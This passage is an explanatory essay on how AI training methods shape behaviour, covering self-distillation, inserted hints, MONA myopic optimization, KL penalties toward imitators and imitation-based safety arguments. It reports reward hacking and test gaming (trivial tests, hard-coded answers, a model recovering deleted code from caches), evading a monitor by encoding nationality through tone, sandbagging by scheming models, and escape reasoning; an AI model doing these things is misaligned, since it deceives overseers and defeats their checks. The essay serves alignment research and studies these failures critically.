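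Suppose that all four attempts at the leap-year function read `return year % 4 == 0`. The model learns nothing from them under ordinary outcome RL. With SDPO, it can read feedback that the function returned True for 1900 when it should have returned False. Suppose this feedback lowers the model's probability of ending the line after `year % 4 == 0` from 0.7 to 0.1 and raises its probability of writing `and` there from 0.2 to 0.8. SDPO multiplies each token's gradient by the logarithm of the new probability over the old, instead of by $r - b$. The multiplier is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about +1.4, for `and`, and $\ln(0.1/0.7)$, or about −1.9, for stopping. The feedback would probably have little effect on the probabilities elsewhere in the line, so training would hardly change those tokens.

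Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of outcome RL that uses the average reward of a group of attempts as its baseline. On 131 competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The training feedback came from half the tests and the final score from the full set, so memorizing the training tests would not have been enough. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent.

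The content of the feedback must have contributed to SDPO's advantage, along with the separate signal for each token, because SDPO still beat GRPO on the programming problems when the experimenters averaged its signals into one number per attempt. The advantage also grew with the size of the model. SDPO did worse than GRPO on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, presumably because the model couldn't make much use of the feedback. If this trend continues, self-distillation will work best on the largest models, which are also the ones that worry people most.

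SDPO can make progress before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on nine programming problems that the original model had less than a 3 percent chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling and 35.6 percent for a running conversation that included the feedback. It also solved one problem, after 321 attempts, that neither alternative solved. The teacher could rarely solve a hard problem after a single round of feedback, but its small corrections accumulated over many attempts.

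### Turning a pass or fail into a target for every token

Many environments return only a pass or a fail. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tried to get detailed targets from that alone, without sample solutions or a stronger teacher. The researchers first taught the model to revise. It attempted a problem, a program checked the final answer, and the prompt continued with a phrase asking the model to start over or, if the answer was right, to rephrase it. The researchers kept about 6,000 cases in which the second version was correct and fine-tuned the model on them.

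Then a frozen copy of this model becomes the teacher. Given one of the student's attempts and whether it passed, the teacher outputs its probabilities at each token, which the student learns to match using the same kind of loss as SDPO. On failed attempts, the teacher and student disagreed mostly on a small fraction of the tokens. In one example, those tokens were part of a faulty argument from symmetry, and the teacher favored the tokens of a valid argument using coordinates.

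The table gives average scores on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. Every method trained on the same questions.

| Training method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Outcome RL (an improved GRPO) | 53.1 | 44.8 |
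| Self-Distillation Zero | 60.3 | 51.5 |

These small models learned more from correcting their own work than from a much stronger model's solutions, which helped least. However, the comparison allows only one pass through the questions, and He and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO might benefit from more. Most of the gain came from the first phase, which took the Qwen model from 49.8 to 57.6. That phase is essentially expert iteration with the failed attempts left in, and it relies on the answer checker to select what the model copies. The method has so far worked only where a program can check the answer, and He and colleagues expect long, exploratory reasoning to be difficult because a false start is not always a mistake.

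### Inserted hints in Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post about the company's coding model, applies the idea to particular moments in a long task. A single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it is hard to tell from a reward at the end which decision was at fault.

Cursor gives the example of a model that tries to call a nonexistent tool. It receives a "Tool not found" error, then makes hundreds of valid calls and perhaps finishes the job, so the mistake barely affects its final reward. To correct the mistake, Cursor goes back to that turn and inserts a reminder listing the available tools. With the reminder, the model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a real alternative. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the reminder. Cursor also used the method for coding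 style and communication, and continued to apply RL to the whole attempt.

Here the target depends on a person or program noticing the bad turn and describing what would have been better, not on whether the attempt succeeded. That is much easier than doing the whole task, and for many kinds of misconduct it may be all that overseers need. A person who couldn't have written the code can still see that the model deleted a failing test, and a hint could discourage this even in an attempt that earned full reward. But training would teach a wrong hint just as easily. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar method that first checks whether a hint leads to a better continuation, and only then trains the model to behave that way without the hint.

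On-policy targets also have a safety advantage. Hints and self-distillation correct text the model itself wrote, so a scheming model would find it harder to escape correction by distinguishing its own writing from other people's.

### Forgetting and misplaced corrections

A signal at every token can also do more damage. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, once with SDPO and once with GRPO. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4 percent on competition mathematics, against 44.7 for GRPO and 32.7 for the starting model. By the end of the sequence, SDPO had fallen to 34.4 percent on mathematics and scored 9.9 percent on tool use, compared with 48.9 before this training. Another version, whose teacher changed more quickly, collapsed after the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its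 starting point in every category.

Hübotter and colleagues had reported the opposite. After training on programming, their model's average on four unrelated measures fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. But that difference was small and followed only one kind of training, while the problem in the later experiment built up over several kinds.

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let $P_0$ be the original model, $S$ the set of successful answers, and $\alpha$ the success rate that training should reach. The smallest change that achieves this, as measured by KL divergence, is

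$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha}{P_0(S)}\,P_0(y) & \text{if } y \in S \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-P_0(S)}\,P_0(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To raise the success rate from 20 to 80 percent, for example, the minimal solution makes each successful answer four times as likely and each failure a quarter as likely. Outcome RL tends toward solutions of this kind. A self-teacher that has read one particular worked answer will also favor its format and line of reasoning, even where other answers are just as good. Wang and colleagues prove that these preferences make the total change larger unless the teacher's targets exactly match the minimal solution.

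The experiments measured skills. If the same is true of conduct, developers who used self-distillation to correct a model's dishonesty and then improve its programming skills might find that the first correction had worn off.

The corrections may also target the wrong tokens. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines the token at which the informed teacher and the student disagree most in programming tasks. In 45 to 71 percent of cases, that token was unrelated to the program's logic (for example, it was part of a comment). It was the primary cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 percent. Letting the teacher continue freely from that point produced a correct solution 13.3 percent of the time, while changing only that token and letting the student continue produced one 9.9 percent of the time. So the signal can improve the rest of the answer even when it doesn't identify the error.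 That is enough to raise scores, but it is weak evidence that developers can locate a bad decision and remove it.

Teachers that are separate models have similar problems. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds substantial noise in their token-level signals and attributes it to the teacher judging text unlike its own. In an experiment in *DIAL-OPD* (2026), training on a random 80 percent of the tokens gave 38.4 percent accuracy, compared with 30.2 percent for training on all of them. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that different tokens may push the parameters in nearly the same direction, or in directions peculiar to one attempt. A large set of targets can therefore contain much less useful information than its size suggests.

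### When the teacher shares the student's flaws

A self-teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra knowledge. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that even this extra knowledge can be harmful. When a model could see the full solution to a math problem, its use of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from about 183 per answer to nine. Fine-tuning the model on 800 of these confident, correct answers lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. Training it instead on 800 correct answers it had written without help lowered the score only to 51.0 percent. The informed answers had taught the model to reason as if it already knew the solution, even on new problems where it didn't.

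Self-distillation can also narrow the range of things a model tries. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* traces this to teachers that judge each attempt in light of another attempt by the same model, so the model's own biases affect the feedback. Drawing more attempts then stops helping. This did not happen in experiments by He and colleagues, where the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose substantially. The effect may depend on what information the teacher is given, but it would be a serious drawback for problems nobody has yet solved.

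None of these experiments involved a model with hidden aims. If a schemer is sandbagging, its informed copy has the same parameters and presumably the same reasons to sandbag. The feedback might make holding back look riskier, or make the right answer so obvious that the copy gives it anyway. Otherwise, the copy's targets may also underperform. A separate, trusted teacher would avoid this problem, but at the frontier such a teacher will often be weaker than the student.

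### What still depends on the grader

Most of these methods start with an outcome check. Expert iteration uses one to choose what to copy, Self-Distillation Zero gives the teacher the result of one, and the usual distillation pipelines use teachers already trained with one. SDPO can learn from an error message before any attempt succeeds, but once an attempt passes, the teacher's prompt presents it as the correct solution. If that attempt cheated by hard-coding the tested years, as in `return year in (2000, 2024)`, the teacher will favor the cheat at every token. Outcome RL would also have reinforced it, but only with the same crude multiplier for the whole line.

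Cursor's experience suggests that this is a practical concern. During training, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache and reverse-engineered it to recover a function signature deleted for the task. In another case it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, but its hints could discourage such tricks only after somebody had noticed them.

The reply most weakens the premise that outcome rewards correct a model less reliably than supervised targets. Much of the case for that premise was that rewards are sparse, but SDPO and Self-Distillation Zero show that developers can turn the result of an outcome check into a target for every token, often with better results than ordinary RL. The reply doesn't address the concern that graders can be mistaken or exploited. The premise that developers must use outcome rewards to go beyond their existing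 sources also mostly holds. Iterated amplification would refute it if it worked on real problems, and developers can already use critiques and hints instead for faults that an overseer can recognize. Targets are still only as good as their source, though the source can now improve as the model does.

This would help the company with the unsolved conjecture considerably. A formal proof checker reports where a proof fails, so the 94 percent of batches without a success would no longer be wasted. An honest model that was struggling could learn from each report. But if a model already had a proof and was withholding it, it could fill its attempts with deliberate errors, and the reports would describe only those errors.

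## The reply that reinforcement learning can be kept short-sighted or close to human imitation

Developers can also accept RL and restrict what it selects for. Some proposals reward each step for how good it looks to an overseer in advance, regardless of its later effects, so that training never reinforces a long plan just because it worked. Others keep the model close to human behavior, either by training it only to imitate people or by penalizing it during RL for moving away from a model trained that way. Both approaches would probably make the model less capable. Researchers disagree about how much less capable, and about how much safer it would be.

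### Judging a step before its results come in

Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen debated the first proposal online. Both saw promise in having models reason in writing and break tasks into parts, which lets them do more than they could unaided. Christiano wanted to train those gains back into the model, but thought imitation would do this badly. He preferred process-based RL, which rewards an action based on an overseer's evaluation of it, not the consequences of carrying it out. The overseer might first read a justification, follow a debate or consult other AI systems. Christiano thought this had roughly the same risks as imitation and a better chance of keeping up with less cautious methods.

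Cohen agreed in a sense, but took a stricter view of what counts as a consequence. If the overseer discusses a proposed action with a large group of people and AI assistants, the proposal already affects that group, even if nobody carries it out. He also thought a new objective was more likely to cause problems than a larger imitator, though neither worried him much. Christiano preferred a smaller model with process-based RL. He doubted that banning RL would achieve much by itself, because expert iteration can also exploit a grader's errors. He said he would quickly change his mind if process-based RL made deceptive models more likely at a given level of ability. Neither had evidence on that point, so the claim of equal risk is an informed guess.

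### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Scoring every step does not by itself make RL short-sighted, because standard RL also credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation $s_i$, ordinary RL favors the action $a$ with the highest value of

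$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where the sum covers all later rewards and $\gamma$ discounts distant ones. MONA favors the action with the highest value of

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if those actions make sense to the overseer.

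Suppose a model has to choose tests for the leap-year function before writing the code. A thorough set includes 1900, which an easy set omits. The overseer gives the thorough set 1.0 and the easy set 0.9. The model's code then earns 0.7 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Without discounting, ordinary RL compares totals of 1.7 and 1.9 and reinforces the easy tests. MONA compares only the overseer's scores for the tests, 1.0 and 0.9, and reinforces the thorough ones. If the overseer overlooks the missing year and scores both sets equally, MONA favors neither, so it can prevent the model from learning to choose easy tests even when the overseer wouldn't notice the trick.

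Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests, another model scored them for correctness but not for coverage, and the first model then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary RL, it had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA, under the same scoring rules, sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

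In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, income minus expenses predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that did not pass on nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). Ordinary RL exceeded that limit while almost never triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favorably, but when the experimenters changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little money she had left over. MONA roughly reached the limit without exceeding it, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

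The third environment was a toy grid in which the agent could block a camera with one box and then collect a reward for pushing both boxes into a hole. When the experimenters lengthened the optimization horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often. With a short horizon and a very noisy overseer, it sometimes failed to do the task, but intermediate settings gave good performance without cheating. Training with MONA could also remove the trick from an agent that initially used it every time.

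Ordinary RL does not always find such schemes. In a fourth environment, Farquhar and colleagues expected agents to collude in auctions. The agents tried to, for instance by encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, but they settled into competitive bidding under both methods.

MONA does not prevent a cheat that fits into one step, such as `return year in (2000, 2024)`, and the model is still rewarded for making a bad step look good to its overseer. The overseer also has to judge each step before seeing its outcome. When the experimenters let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and based approval on the result, the hidden signals returned. MONA also removes only the incentive that RL creates for cheating over several steps, so a model that already tends to cheat this way may continue.

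### Rewards that see only behavior

Byrnes, who researches AI modeled loosely on the brain, thinks nearly every reward in use has a deeper flaw. These rewards depend only on a model's visible behavior and the state of the world, so a penalty for stealing is in effect a penalty for getting caught stealing. Because no overseer catches everything, training reinforces "follow the rules" less consistently than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them," and Byrnes expects the second motive to win out.

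Developers might set traps, giving the model apparent opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail but still wants to get out, so nobody would expect him to stay in his cell if a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open. By the same reasoning, a model trained with traps would get better at recognizing them.

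Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, replied that rewards cover a limited and currently short stretch of time, so training should not reinforce misconduct that benefits the model only later. He added that overseers with AI assistants need only be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes accepted that good assistants might stop minor misconduct from growing into something worse, but maintained that the model would still want to escape if it were sure of success. He also expects future systems to form plans that span much longer periods than anything in their training, as a ten-year-old can plan a thirty-year career.

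He argues from what would earn the most reward, but acknowledges that RL often fails to find the best strategy. He also thinks the argument applies to language models only if their competence comes to depend mainly on RL. As a remedy, he favors a reward that also depends on what the model is thinking. A commenter pointed out that a model might learn to fake that signal too.

### Whether valuable work divides into short steps

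Byrnes's main objection to MONA itself is that it would leave a model unable to do much. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he describes a version in which the model thinks for any length of time without access to the outside world, then proposes a step. Auditors score some of these proposals before anyone acts on them, and each score changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. He agrees that this prevents one serious problem, in which training accidentally rewards small grabs for power and the model gradually makes larger ones. But he expects it to limit the model, because every step has to look good to someone who has not been working on the project.

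Suppose a model designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. An auditor would have to redo much of the design work to tell whether this is the one question that matters or one of a million that sound equally sensible. Similarly, if the model requests $225 for a laser safety standard to check a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is unsure of the rule. Training would then favor requests that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones the model needs. A model trained only to pass the audit has no incentive to make the project succeed. Byrnes thinks the resulting loss of ability could be total for very advanced systems, though he bases this on brain-like designs and warns that it may not apply to language models.

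Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this. They doubt that MONA could have produced move 37, the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. But an overseer doesn't need to be able to finish the project, only to judge whether a step helps, and could ask a research team or a prediction market. MONA can also surpass imitation. If $\pi$ is an expert and the approval for each step equals the reward that the expert would go on to collect from there, then the trained model satisfies

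$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\pi}(s)$$

in every situation $s$, where $V$ is the expected total reward. The model chooses the best next step on the assumption that the expert will take over, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice. The proof assumes perfect optimization and an approval score that is exactly right, so it shows that a short-sighted method can exceed its expert without showing that real overseers would get it there.

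The experiments can't settle the matter because the language-model tasks had only two steps. The case for accepting the loss also varies by field. A company that can use a formal proof checker has little reason to give up the outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues see most value in MONA where outcomes are hard to evaluate, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. One commenter went further, preferring to accept the same loss of performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. He expected that the first AI systems to greatly speed up safety research would not have undetectable long-term hacks.

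Byrnes also doubts that short-sighted training guarantees a short-sighted model. Auditors approve of steps they expect to turn out well. A model that predicts their approval will therefore track long-term consequences, and could develop goals about them.

### Why an imitator of people might be safe

The second group of proposals relies on human behavior as the safeguard. Cohen and Hutter, in a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. A model that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Since imitation training pushes a model toward being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain in detail how the training would fail.

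The most relevant attempt adapts an argument by Hubinger and colleagues. In this version, training might produce a scheming subroutine inside the imitator that detects when it is in training and copies people faithfully only until deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two answers.

The first is that such a subroutine would not need to represent the fact that it is in training. It exists only because it helps to predict what people do, and for that purpose it can treat its choices as affecting nothing beyond the current computation. It need not represent itself as running on a computer on Earth that will still be there after the next update. This seems less reassuring for language models, whose training data includes a lot of text about how developers train and deploy them. A subroutine could have this information without applying it to itself, but applying it does not look difficult.

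Cohen and Hutter's second answer is that training updates should gradually repurpose the parameters of a scheming part of the network. Another part, the imitator, has to work out what a person would do. During training, the schemer only permits the network to output that answer, and a constant "yes" would do just as well. A schemer that copied its demonstrations perfectly would still escape correction, but they think that even a superintelligence could not bring the gradient close to zero when its only real choice is whether to approve. They do not consider this argument conclusive. It depends on the network's architecture, and gets more complicated if the schemer and the imitator share parameters.

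The argument covers only models that imitate people, not all models trained on supervised targets. For example, DeepSeek trained one model to match specialist models that had already gone through RL. Its targets were not human behavior, so the observation about what humans have never done does not apply to it.

### What pure imitation gives up

In reply to a proposal based on this argument, Byrnes said that pure imitation would sacrifice far too much ability. People keep learning as they work on a problem for weeks or months, and a model that imitates a person's outputs doesn't acquire that learning process.

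Byrnes illustrates this with chess. Suppose the program AlphaZero learns by playing against itself until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A second model is then trained on the full record of how AlphaZero improved, and is asked to continue improving to 3500 without further updates to its parameters. Byrnes is confident that the second model would fail. The other participant at first agreed, but later said that a future imitator could succeed if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

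Developers could instead add a separate system that keeps updating the model as it works. Byrnes thinks this would solve the problem of ability, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator, so the safety argument would no longer cover it. If a Pac-Man agent learned from players who were kind to the ghosts and then trained by RL to raise its score, it would soon stop being kind. His opponent, however, had in mind a system that imitates people so faithfully over long periods that it also learns the way they do. Such a system would avoid the objection, but nobody has yet shown how to build one.

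### A penalty for drifting from the imitator

Developers can also let RL improve an imitator while charging it for every departure. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the usual objective, in which training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

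The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the fine-tuned model from which RL starts, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from it. The reference model itself has zero penalty, so the best model under this objective must earn enough extra reward to at least offset its own penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model's divergence on any prompt is therefore at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 10 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural).

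This limits how much more likely RL can make any particular behavior. If the reference model does something with probability $q$ and the trained model does it with probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Anything the reference model never does remains impossible. If the reference model does something with probability $q$, making that behavior certain requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/q)$. Ten nats are enough for something it does once in 22,000 attempts, and could raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion behavior to about 39 percent. A penalty therefore has to be very tight to keep a rare disaster rare, which leaves RL less room to improve the model.

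The reference model also has to be trustworthy. In *RL but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and two colleagues consider a reference model that has only learned to imitate a trusted person. The model is uncertain what the person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. These actions rarely appear in samples from the imitator, but RL favors whichever of them earn reward. The paper proves that, for an idealized imitator, a policy can behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then pursue nearly maximal reward, with only a small total divergence from the imitator. The size of that divergence depends mainly on how simply the reward and the unprecedented event can be described, and hardly at all on how safe the person was. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

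In a small experiment that showed part of this, an agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The open model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. When allowed to diverge from the reference model by 20 nats over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies reliably earned the reward for neutral sentiment. Most of the divergence came when the teacher first fell silent, because Mixtral readily continued the pattern after that. Another model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher 88.7 percent of the time. The agent was too weak to test the theorem, but it found a simple, inhuman behavior that staying close to the reference model did not prevent.

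Cohen and his colleagues suggest a more cautious reference model. It would consider every plausible account of how the trusted person behaves and give each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. The probability left over would be its chance of asking for help. With high probability, limiting how far a system diverges from this model is at least as strict as limiting how far it diverges from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the model efficiently, and Cohen and his colleagues expect such a system to be only moderately superhuman.

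### How far the starting point shapes reinforcement learning

Even without a penalty, a model's state before RL may influence what RL finds. Geodesic, a group that studies this influence, published a toy model in 2026. A model chooses among a few actions, and $\pi_i$ is its probability of choosing action $i$. RL changes the score $\theta_i$ behind that probability at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

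where $r_i$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ is the current average. An action gains from being better than average, but also from being common already. If two actions are equally good and better than a third, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r_1 - \bar r)$$

so whichever of the two starts out more likely keeps extending its lead.

Suppose that doing a task honestly works 80 percent of the time and cheating always works. If the model starts out honest in 30 percent of attempts, cheats in 1 percent and fails in the rest, the average reward is 0.25. The push toward honesty is 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.165, and the push toward cheating is only 0.0075, so honesty spreads first. But once the model is honest in 95 percent of attempts and cheats in the other 5, the average reward is 0.81. Honest attempts average only 0.8, so training now pushes the model away from honesty.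 In this example, a good starting point delays cheating but doesn't prevent it, and a few unlucky samples early on can shorten the delay.

The starting point has a more lasting effect when two motives earn equal reward. Geodesic gave the model an aligned motive and a misaligned one that led to the same behavior in training. RL amplified whichever was more common at the start. The training curves were indistinguishable, and the difference appeared only in new situations.

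*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) produced a similar effect in real language models by fine-tuning them to contain two personas, called Alice and Bob. RL on Bob's set of questions raised accuracy there but reduced it to 0 percent on Alice's set, although the underlying questions were identical. The model had not lost the knowledge; RL had selected the Bob persona. Because the personas were artificial, the experiment shows that RL can select among existing policies in this way, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

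A more realistic test gave a discouraging result for anyone who hopes to prepare a model well before RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. Between pretraining and RL, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing the aligned action in fictional scenarios, another trained on 230,000 about AI systems choosing the misaligned action, and the third trained on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

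On multiple-choice questions close to those documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more varied conversations, the aligned and misaligned versions behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. On tasks where the models acted as agents, including some impossible coding problems that gave them an incentive to cheat, the three did not differ significantly on average. On most of the conversational tests, further RL improved behavior more than the choice of documents did, which is not what one would expect from Byrnes's Pac-Man example.

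This does not refute the toy model, because fictional stories may have barely changed how the models approached a coding task in the first place. OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and the 340 million tokens in each set may have been too few. Demonstrations of good conduct, or documents used earlier in pretraining, might have a more lasting effect.

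## Whether ability beyond the human range depends on outcome rewards

Short-sighted training and closeness to human imitation both limit what developers can gain from outcome rewards. These limits matter more when more of a model's ability comes from those rewards. The argument's second premise is that any ability beyond the level of the available demonstrators has to come from outcome rewards. The best evidence for this comes from board games. The premise is harder to judge for language models, because RL on a language model starts from a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

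### What human games could not teach a Go program

The original AlphaGo began by imitating human experts and then improved through RL. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), saw no human games at all. It started with random moves and played against itself. At each position it searched through possible continuations, which gave it a set of move probabilities $\pi$ that were usually better than the network's own probabilities $p$. When the game ended it also had the result $z$, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, to compare with the network's forecast $v$. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training minimized

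$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on games between human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero played better within a day of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Predicting good players' moves and playing well are different targets, and in Go, training for the second produced much stronger play. But the second term of the loss function is supervised, with the search providing a target for every legal move, so the loss is not purely an outcome reward. The game's result was indispensable because it was the program's only source of information about which positions were worth reaching, but it influenced the choice of moves largely through these dense targets.

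Go is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. The rules determine who won, playing a game takes little compute, and one player always wins even when both move at random, so there is something to learn from the first game. By contrast, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, because it could write so many different things.

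David Silver and the RL pioneer Richard Sutton nevertheless extended the lesson to AI in general in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that human data can't contain discoveries that people have yet to make, and that agents will have to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. The point about data is hard to dispute, but a model trained on human data might still make a discovery by combining what it learned in ways that no person has tried.

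### Depth from rewards, breadth from imitation

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more qualified case for RL in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He asks why RL has worked so well for reasoning models when, by his estimate, it gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. His best guess is that the two methods teach different things. RL teaches a narrow task in great depth, and performance passes through the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve", as it did with DeepMind's Go and Atari programs. Pretraining teaches a bit of everything. Models that learn this way can surpass people at some tasks, but Ord expects progress at least to slow near the top of the human range, where there are no better techniques left to copy. He compares this to a poor country that grows quickly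 until it reaches the economic frontier, then more slowly.

On this view, models gain deep ability in particular subjects at the expense of generality. DeepMind had hoped that training its system on one Atari game would help it play others, but the training usually hindered it. Its superhuman Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Ord predicts that as developers rely more on RL, models will improve mainly on the subjects that developers choose to train, with fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If he is right, the second premise applies to each subject separately, and a developer would need one set of outcome rewards to surpass human experts at proving theorems and another to surpass them at designing drugs.

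The Atari comparison may not carry over to models that start with broad knowledge, though, and Ord offers the whole account as a hypothesis.

Byrnes thinks that RL has contributed much less so far. Random text is almost never competent, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he says that the explanation for current language models' competent output is "99 percent" that a person would write something similar in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model produces a hard mathematical proof: $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RL from human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after RL with rewards that a program can check. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 156 bits of the improvement, and all the later RL for about eight.

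Those eight bits raise the success rate from one attempt in a thousand to almost one in three, which is a large practical difference. The example also assumes that pretraining gets the model to 0.1 percent. For a proof unlike anything people write, pretraining might leave the probability at one in a trillion, and then RL would have no successes to reinforce. Byrnes expects the balance to change, arguing that a language model could become superintelligent only through far more selection for competence, with far less influence from human text. He therefore accepts something close to the second premise for future systems but denies that it describes the models people were using when he wrote.

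### Imitators that surpass their teachers

A model trained only by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on online games by players below a fixed rating. The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, a large gap in chess, even though nobody had labeled which moves were good.

The trick was to sample at a low temperature. If a model gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a)$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ uses

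$$\pi_\tau(a) \propto \pi(a)^{1/\tau}$$

which favors the likeliest actions more strongly as $\tau$ falls. The effect is close to a majority vote among the players in the training set. Weak players make plenty of mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, so the most popular move is often better than the move any one of them would have played.

Lowering the temperature acts like a vote, so it makes a mistake rarer only if most people avoid it. In the leap-year function, if 30 percent of the programmers forgot the century rule, a model that imitates them perfectly forgets it only about 3 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.25. But if 60 percent of the programmers had forgotten the rule, the same temperature would raise the model's error rate from 60 to about 84 percent.

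Zhang and colleagues found a limit of this kind when their model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They attributed this to less variety in the data. The method also does not help find a move that hardly anyone would consider, such as AlphaGo's move 37. It shows that an imitator can outperform its sources, but the second premise depends on whether it can outperform the best of them. A vote among the world's leading mathematicians, for example, is unlikely to settle a conjecture that none of them has been able to prove or disprove.

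### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

In 2025 researchers began to argue about whether RL gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has. Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, then over $N$ problems

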